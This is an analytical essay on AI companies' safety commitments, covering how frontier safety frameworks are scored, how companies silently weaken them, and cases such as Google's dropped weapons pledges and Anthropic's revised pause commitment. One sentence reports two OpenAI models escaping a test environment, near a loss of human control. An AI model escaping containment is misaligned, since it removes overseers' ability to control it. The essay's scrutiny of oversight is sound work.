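Seven people died in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after managers overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because it looked like typical misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But she became convinced from NASA's records that the managers had followed the agency's rules.

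Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), traces NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger back almost ten years. The shuttle's booster rockets sometimes came back damaged. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a warning, then found a local cause, fixed it and classed the risk as acceptable. Each step seemed reasonable, but together they widened the range of damage that NASA would tolerate. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

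She uses "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody outside the engineering group stopped the process. The term describes how the structure of an organization, and of its relations with regulators, keeps people from understanding what others are doing, even when nobody is hiding anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied on briefings from the same engineers whose work they were checking. NASA had the data before the accident, but nobody had charted temperature against booster damage across all the launches until two investigators, who were not engineers, did so afterward and found a clear link.

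The same thing could happen to the hiring tool. Suppose its rules cap the gap in error rates at 2 points but allow documented exceptions. One version has a gap of 2.3 points, which the team traces to an unusual customer and approves. The next two versions have gaps of 2.7 and 3.2 points, and the team compares each with the version before it. The officer who signs reads a one-page summary that describes the gap as "in line with the last release". The company ends up well outside its own limit even though its staff filled in every form correctly.

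Threats of punishment do little to prevent this, because the people involved don't think they are breaking a rule. Vaughan suggests that regulators should visit often enough to notice what insiders take for granted. Embedded evaluators could do something similar if they see several releases in a row.

### How a public commitment can bind

Companies also have reasons to keep their stated principles. Staff may protest or leave, as happened at Google in 2018, and customers may go elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Mittelstadt is more doubtful, arguing that reputational risk matters only while the public is paying attention.

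Frontier safety frameworks are meant to use this pressure through if-then commitments, which tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, made the case for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious non-expert a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of carrying out a catastrophic chemical or biological attack. A company could then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such help, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

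People who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on this promise. If the capability never appears, the company has spent little beyond the cost of testing. If it may appear in two years, safeguard developers have a deadline and test designers know what to look for. Companies might even compete on safeguards if they could not sell their best models without them.

Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and argued that regulation would have to follow. He also thought the approach suited a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Much of the damage from a biased hiring tool would build up this way.

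He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the original commitments as "forcing functions", which were supposed to work because missing a public safety standard would be embarrassing. He believes that without something like its policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. The goal gave departments with different priorities a reason to cooperate. This is an insider's judgment about a policy he worked on, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without it. He also says he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

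### When breaking a commitment pays

A hypothetical example shows how outside scrutiny could change a decision. A company has promised to run a safety test before every release. Skipping the test would save it $8 million by getting a model to market sooner. If outsiders detect the breach, the company will lose $20 million through canceled contracts, resignations and fines.

Suppose a company has promised to run a test that costs $8 million, and would lose $20 million if caught skipping it. If the company cares only about money, it will keep its promise when the chance of detection is at least 40%, because the expected penalty is then at least as large as the cost of the test. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $4 million, so skipping the test saves the company $4 million on average. At 50%, the expected penalty is $10 million, so skipping the test loses $2 million on average.

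A bigger penalty could also work, but at 20% detection it would have to reach $40 million. The fine under SB 53 is at most $1 million for a single violation, so customers, staff and investors would have to impose nearly all of the penalty. Loose wording lowers the expected cost of a breach. If outsiders detect half of all breaches but the company can use the wording to avoid the penalty for half of those, the expected cost falls to $5 million and breaking the promise becomes profitable again.

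The model leaves out sincere motives. Some managers would run the test even if nobody could find out whether they had, because they think it protects people. The model also assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic over one of its security standards. Some people thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access to an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while others thought it required less. The company could have met the standard on one reading but not the other without anyone acting in bad faith.

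Vaughan doubts that organizations usually calculate like this. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. A large AI company deciding on a launch date may well calculate more than those public bodies did. The example is most useful for commitments that a company knows it is about to break.

### The case for discretion

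A company may have good reasons to keep its commitments flexible. Anthropic loosened several of its own in February 2026, and Karnofsky defends the change partly by citing Claude Opus 4. The company released that model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required a pause in such cases could stop a company for years over a danger that might not exist.

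Rigid rules can also lead staff who find a requirement unreasonable to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and burdensome rules with small benefits can turn people against safety work in general. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, describes two further justifications for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One is that a company that slows down alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. The other is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

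In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust and notes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

The argument for discretion is strongest where nobody can yet measure the risk well, and much weaker for things a company controls, such as publishing its test results or naming the person who decides. A drawback of discretion is that a company is unlikely to be embarrassed about missing a standard it never clearly stated. METR's original proposal partly addressed this problem. It allowed a company to carry on in some cases if its rivals were scaling up dangerously, but required the company to tell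 its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this exception.

### What outsiders should expect to see

The theories lead to different expectations about the public record. Some follow directly from the original texts, and others are reasonable extensions of the theories to AI companies.

| Explanation | What an outsider should observe | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
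| Principles without enforcement | Companies with the same principle adopt conflicting requirements, and publishing a principle changes little by itself | Their products may need different rules |
| Ethics washing | Promises multiply when scandal or regulation threatens, and are vaguest where keeping them would cost most | A scandal can also prompt sincere reform |
| Decoupling | Companies report procedures but few results, and hide unfavorable changes more than favorable ones | The staff who describe a revision may simply care most about its new measures |
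| Structural secrecy | Disclosure is patchy, but favorable and unfavorable changes go missing about equally often | A company may write its summaries carelessly |
| Incentives | Companies keep promises that outsiders can check more often than promises they cannot | Promises that are easy to check may also be easy to keep |
| Reasonable discretion | Companies explain their departures, and mostly loosen rules that proved costly or impossible to measure | A company can find good reasons for a self-serving change |

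The contrast between decoupling and structural secrecy is the easiest to put into numbers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses it to interpret measured rates of undisclosed change. Suppose a company makes 20 changes that weaken its framework and 20 that strengthen it, and its account of the changes leaves out 16 of the 40. Under structural secrecy, it should omit roughly eight of each kind, though the omissions may cluster in sections that the people writing the account didn't work on. Under decoupling, perhaps 13 of the 16 omissions would be changes that weaken the framework.

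Even a lopsided count would not prove that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. Zhu points out that the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. Interviews with practitioners or early drafts of the accounts would be better evidence of motive.

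## Scoring the written frameworks against fixed criteria

Outsiders can read what a company has promised, though they can rarely establish why it behaves as it does. To compare promises across companies, a reviewer draws up a list of criteria, searches each document for passages that meet them, and scores the result. Reviewers have done this mainly with frontier safety frameworks, which are public, fairly short and similar in purpose.

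*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early rubric from GovAI, proposes seven criteria in three groups. The effectiveness criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, the adherence criteria cover whether the company is likely to follow it, and the assurance criteria cover whether outsiders can check either of these. The rubric also has 21 indicators, such as whether the product team can interfere with the staff who carry out the framework. Experts would grade a framework from A to F on each criterion, in a survey, in rounds of grading and discussion, or in an audit with access to confidential information.

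Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real companies. They warned that graders would interpret an abstract idea like robustness differently, and that a company could learn from their rubric what to improve but not how. In a study for SaferAI, published in December 2025 and since revised, Stelling and colleagues tried to solve both problems with much narrower criteria.

### How the SaferAI study works

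Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and finance to advanced AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it covers it partly, and 50% that it covers it moderately, with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider".

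The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgments. For each one, they published the score, any relevant quotations, their reasons and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that disputes its score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks they misread. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency.

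The researchers ignored model cards and research papers, which SaferAI had counted in its 2024 ratings. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a model card may record something the company did only once. Counting every document would also have favored companies that publish a lot.

Readers who see only the total might not realize how much it depends on the weights. Covering the main known risks is worth 5% of the overall score. A commitment to stop development or deployment when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%, so a framework without one could score as high as 96.75%.

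### Risk tolerance and the paired indicators

The criteria on thresholds draw on three concepts from older industries. One is risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept less than a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to more than $500 million of economic damage.

Nobody can measure that chance directly before a release, so the company needs signals it can measure. A key risk indicator is a signal of how high the risk is. OpenAI's framework has one for AI that speeds up AI research, with a threshold of a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A key control indicator is a signal of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

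The two indicators form the if-then pair on which frontier safety frameworks are based. The company should also be able to show that meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

Suppose a company tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a very damaging cyberattack, and estimates that a model past its risk threshold would raise the chance to 20% without safeguards. If the risk is proportional to the share of hostile requests that get through, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of them, because 5% of 20% is 1%. If tests show that 8% get through, the remaining risk is 1.6% and the release has to wait. Assuming proportionality is optimistic because attackers can try again, so a careful company would allow fewer than 5% of hostile requests through.

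No company in the study sets out this reasoning in full. None scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, or above 50% for showing that its pairs of thresholds would keep risk below a stated tolerance.

### What the study found

| Dimension | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice of every peer combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: known dangers, unknown dangers, and how harm could happen | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
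| Risk analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment: security, safeguards and monitoring | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance: decisions, internal challenge, audit, oversight and disclosure | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column combines the highest score any company earned on each criterion, using the study's weights. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, they find that even the combined score is low, so the necessary methods may not exist yet.

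Some of the best commitments come from companies that don't build the most advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the top score. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has the only well-defined management committee for AI risk, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. The leading developers may be able to learn from these companies. But these companies may also find ambitious promises easy to make because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

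Almost no framework commits the company to looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine companies scored 0% on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon earned its 10% by noting that its red teams help reveal new capabilities early. A framework that covers only known dangers could miss new ones that a new kind of model creates.

Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Without an absolute limit, some companies use their competitors as a reference point. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger level without equivalent protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended this flexibility, arguing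 that a fixed standard could penalize a careful company while others carry on. But if every company measures itself against the rest, all of their standards can fall together.

Independent oversight is also rare in the written frameworks. The median score for having a senior risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic describes such a role in detail. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for involving internal auditors. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for board oversight. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also found that companies lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

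Within risk treatment, the frameworks scored lowest on measures against loss of human control, with a median of 6%. Most described research plans instead of safeguards. The escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026 was at least close to a loss of human control.

These scores are for documents from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the score is weak evidence about the rules it follows now.

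### One clause, scored and rewritten

In the version of its framework in the study, Google DeepMind writes, "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments". The stated purpose is to inform how the company develops and deploys its models. Google DeepMind could keep this promise without consulting anyone outside the company.

One of the 65 criteria is whether independent outsiders review the company's methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Its checklist requires a process for the review, an explanation of how the company picks the experts, and a guarantee of their independence. The sentence being scored has none of these, but the researchers gave it 10% because it shows some awareness that outside opinion can help, which fits the description of that score.

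The same sentence is quoted under other criteria, with different results. The score for outside verification of safeguards was 0% because the sentence doesn't mention verification. The score for sharing test results was 50%, mostly because of another passage, in which the company says it aims to inform governments about serious unmitigated risks.

A version that outsiders could check might read:

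> Before the first public release of each new frontier model, two organizations with no financial ties to Google will review our tests for dangerous capabilities. They will have at least 20 working days. By the day of release we will publish their names and their conclusions in their own words, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If they have not finished, we will delay the release.

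On the day of the release, anyone could look for the two names and the conclusions. The trigger also affects whether outsiders can check a promise. Google DeepMind has internal "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be approaching a dangerous level, but a review tied to one of these would be hard to check because outsiders can't see when a model reaches it. Even under the rewritten clause, the company could avoid the review by calling a new model an update. A careful drafter would define "new", perhaps by the amount of computing power used in training.

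The rewrite would probably score 75%, losing marks because it doesn't explain how Google DeepMind chooses the reviewers. The higher score on this criterion alone would raise the company's total of 20% by only about half a percentage point. Because a large improvement in one clause barely changes the total, the study's individual judgments are a better guide to any particular promise.

Google DeepMind might reasonably object to the new wording. Few organizations have the expertise to review these tests, and one slow reviewer could delay a launch. The original sentence also allows for consultations that nobody has planned yet. The company could keep that sentence and add the firmer wording for the releases that matter most.

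### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores measure what companies have written, and a company can break even a clear promise. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Its framework from the following month still scored 75% for its commitment to report risks publicly.

A commitment can also be easy to check and still require very little. xAI's framework allows release if a model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. An outsider with access to the model could verify that number, but few people would call a model honest if it lied 49% of the time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect when a threshold is too loose or an auditor lacks the necessary skills.

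The scores also depend on judgment, especially around the boundary between 25% and 50%. The researchers call xAI's commitment to pause "heavily hedged" because the company says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a dangerous system. They gave xAI 50% for its pause policy, the same score as OpenAI, which commits to halting development at its critical thresholds. The numerical conditions that xAI sets for release partly explain the score, but another reader could easily have given it 25%.

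Disagreements of this size can change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point, and moving either company one step on coverage of known risks, such as from 50% to 75%, changes its total by 1.25 points. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is much too large for one or two disputed judgments to explain. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for their scores, so others can check for favoritism, but G42's rank still deserves extra caution.

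Stelling and colleagues say that they kept reviewing the scores until few disagreements remained. That process makes the scores more consistent, but it can't show how closely a separate team would have agreed, because the reviewers saw the first scores before giving their own opinions.

Averaging the scores can also hide a serious gap. A framework with perfect scores in three dimensions and zero in the fourth would get 75%, even if the fourth were the one that connects dangerous test results to a decision. Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade for this reason. For anyone who needed one, they suggested multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a zero in any group makes the total zero. Multiplication also better fits the six links between a principle and a release decision, because if any link fails, the principle can no longer affect the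 decision.

Critics can also question the choice of ideal. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their methods over decades, partly by investigating accidents. An AI company has no comparable record from which to calculate the yearly chance of a biological attack that its model made possible. The number it published might be little better than a guess, though even a rough estimate would give critics something specific to challenge. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they argue that regulators and investors may expect similar assurance from any industry with dangers on this scale, and that learning from accidents is a poor plan when the harm could be irreversible. The 54% figure supports them, because it consists entirely of commitments that some AI company has already made.

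The method is hardest to defend when a company writes vaguely but behaves well. Suppose one company promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" and does so before every release, while another promises a detailed outside review and skips it. The second company scores higher. Stelling and colleagues concede this and say nobody can tell the two companies apart without independent auditing. They defend the method on the grounds that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a sparse framework is itself a failing.

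That defense is persuasive if a framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. It is weaker if the framework is mainly a working document that helps staff learn, and the researchers leave open which purpose should come first. California's SB 53 has made accountability more important, but it also rewards loose wording, which gives companies a legal reason to ignore the study's advice.

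### Using the criteria for fairness and transparency

The study hardly covers bias. The criterion on known risks covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so a company gets no credit there for a careful policy on discrimination. This may partly explain Cohere's last place. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere also left out some catastrophic risks because it considered the research on them immature.

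Much of the method would still work for the older principles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists biased outputs alongside cyberattacks among the harms of advanced AI, and describes traditional risk management as useful for dealing with such risks. The study's 20 governance criteria would need little change, since a fairness rule also needs an owner, an auditor and a way for staff to report violations. Most of the criteria on protecting a model's weights from theft would not apply.

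The paired indicators also apply to the hiring tool. Suppose 10,000 qualified women apply through it each year, and its wrongful rejection rate is 6 percentage points higher for them than for qualified men, which means 600 additional wrongful rejections. If the company tolerates a gap of 2 points, or 200 rejections, it needs a safeguard, such as a second look by a recruiter, that reverses at least 400 of the 600. The gap is the risk indicator, and the share of mistakes that recruiters correct is the control indicator.

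Fairness is in one respect easier to score than catastrophic risk, because hiring mistakes are common enough to count. But reviewers would first have to choose a definition of fairness, and a company that had chosen a different one could reasonably object to a low score. Microsoft's 2022 goal of minimizing disparities between groups would probably score about 25% as a risk tolerance, because it identifies the harm but sets no maximum.

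Transparency fits the percentage indicators less well because it is mostly a duty to tell people something. A reviewer can often use yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the company published a model card by the release date and whether it told applicants that software had assessed them.

Two general standards offer criteria that cover both principles. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. The organization must assess risks, consider the effects of its systems on individuals and society, carry out internal audits and have senior management review the results. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits. Outside auditors can certify an organization against the standard.

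The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary and comes closer to the content of the principles. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is fairness, with harmful bias managed, and another is accountability and transparency. Organizations that use it should evaluate fairness and bias, document the results, and decide how much risk they will tolerate.

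A reviewer could use either standard to ask whether the company considered the hiring tool's effects on applicants, whether it tested for bias and kept the results, and whether someone outside the product team checked the work. A company could answer yes to all three questions and still have decided that a gap of 10 points was acceptable, because neither standard sets a limit. The reviewer has to find a limit elsewhere, such as the four-fifths ratio that US agencies use for hiring or a number that the company itself has published.

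## Tracking changes to published commitments

A published limit is useful to a reviewer only while the company keeps it. xAI used to require that a model be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test before release, and SaferAI's researchers gave it credit for stating a number. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, and Zhu found no published account of the change. Anyone who still relies on SaferAI's old score is crediting xAI with a rule it has dropped.

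xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. Some of the new wording was vaguer or weaker, with no clear justification. The researchers cautioned that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text, or may be correcting a commitment that it had judged badly in the first place. Outsiders can hardly distinguish either from a retreat unless the company explains what it changed and why.

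### How to measure silent revision

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks and whatever each company published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had released at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may".

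Each commitment received one of six codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or a non-binding section, or newly added. Zhu checks six features of a commitment for material changes, including how firm the obligation is and what the company must disclose. Deleting an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because the list defines what the rule covers, but deleting one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

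For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The answer puts the change in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** Meta's 2026 changelog states that the company's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft used to promise a discussion of improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction.
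- **Silent:** OpenAI dropped a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

Partly announced changes could reasonably count either way, so Zhu calculates the silent revision rate twice:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, of which 8 are announced, 5 partly announced and 7 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The 25-percentage-point gap is the share of changes the company mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened.

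### What companies leave out

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate. The other eight contain 392 material changes.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
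| Microsoft, February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

A company can write a long account of a revision without clearly identifying most of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision and clearly identified 28 of the 86 changes, while Google DeepMind identified 14 of 27 in 358 words. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

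Most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Across all 12 pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 cases (75%). That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, about 48% of material changes loosened a commitment. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

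The companies' accounts also omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% versus 52% under the strict standard). Zhu takes this as support for decoupling, since structural secrecy gives no reason to expect companies to omit weakenings more often.

Under the lenient standard, however, the difference almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies left out both kinds about equally often, as structural secrecy predicts, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. The evidence for decoupling therefore comes more from vague descriptions than from omissions. If a company writes that it has "refined" its thresholds, readers will assume the change is an improvement, even when it isn't.

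### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model from Anthropic first coded the changes using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, had the model repeat the coding three times, and re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat differed from the existing codes. No second person coded the changes independently, and Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, also settled the disputes.

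The checks lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. Agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

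The evidence for decoupling also depends on that line. Only 54 strengthenings had an account to check, and recoding ten of them from announced to partly announced would erase the gap between 70% and 52%. Random errors would be unlikely to run so consistently in one direction, and the gap remained after Zhu's rechecks. Still, recoding by a second person or by a model from a different developer would be a better test. The developer matters because 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own revisions. Zhu has published the materials needed for both tests.

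The count gives every change equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause adds as much to the total as cutting a meeting from twice a year to once. It also doesn't distinguish a retreat from a sensible correction. In 2024, Anthropic allowed itself six months of improvements to a model before a full reassessment, up from three. It explained in its changelog that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. A reader could accept that explanation and still consider the change a weakening. The rate measures whether outsiders have the chance to judge changes, and individual cases show what judgments they can reach.

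### Google removes its pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 AI Principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It covered weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of pledges. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the old wording from screenshots. When they asked Google about the change, a spokesperson sent them a company blog post, *Responsible AI*, which says Google is "updating" its principles around three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The post doesn't mention the deleted pledges. Zhu's study covers only frontier safety frameworks, but under its rules the deletion would still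 count as silent, because a general statement like this doesn't disclose it. The same post describes in some detail what Google had added to its Frontier Safety Framework that day.

Google gave reasons for the update as a whole. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and international bodies had since published standards that companies could share. It also cited global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with the same values should build AI that "supports national security".

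*Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that Google had replaced the prohibitions with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google also says it will follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. An outsider could have used the 2018 text to show that a weapons contract broke Google's commitments. The same contract is now acceptable if Google judges the balance to be favorable, and it does not have to publish that judgment.

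Human rights groups objected within days. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that speeds up decisions to kill, and called for binding law instead of self-regulation. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the change a broken promise and the new language vague. Google's point about general-purpose technology partly answers these objections, because an army and a hospital may use the same model. But it supports a narrower pledge, such as one against building weapons to order, better than it supports having none.

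By May 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and its leadership did not back down after a protest letter from close to 600 employees, according to Fortune (2026). A similar protest in 2018 had led Google to let Project Maven, its drone-imagery contract, lapse. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. Outsiders cannot tell which rule the reviewers applied. The old pledge might not have ruled out the Gemini agreement, but it would have required Google to explain why the agreement was allowed.

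### Anthropic and the commitment to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. It loosened this commitment in October 2024 and again in February 2026. The press covered the second change, but Zhu counts the first as silent.

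Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once. Its leaders could approve simpler temporary measures, provided these gave the same level of assurance. The changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes the revision as maintaining the commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader of the changelog would not have learned that the revision had dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic could defend the changelog's description, since the temporary measures had to be equally good and the policy still required a pause in training in some cases.

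Version 3.0 removed most of the remaining commitments. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt stronger security against state-backed theft. It still commits to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, but only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

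The company's announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives three reasons. First, its tests sometimes could not determine whether a model, such as Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require, since the research organization RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

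Critics doubted the promise as much as the reasoning. Zvi quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had earlier told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and cited the policy's text as proof. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has replied that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed they would not move. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should be held accountable.

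GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were hostile to the change at first but ended up mildly in favor of it. They argue that a pause would have been a credible public warning and that a written admission of high risk will not have the same effect. They also argue that other companies may copy the retreat but not Anthropic's additions, chiefly a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

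Anthropic was more open about this change than Google was about its own, though it never used the word "pause" in its announcement. Zhu coded the change as announced because the company said plainly that it was loosening commitments it could not meet alone. A stricter coder might have called it partly announced. In the same revision, Anthropic made other changes that it did not identify. It stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

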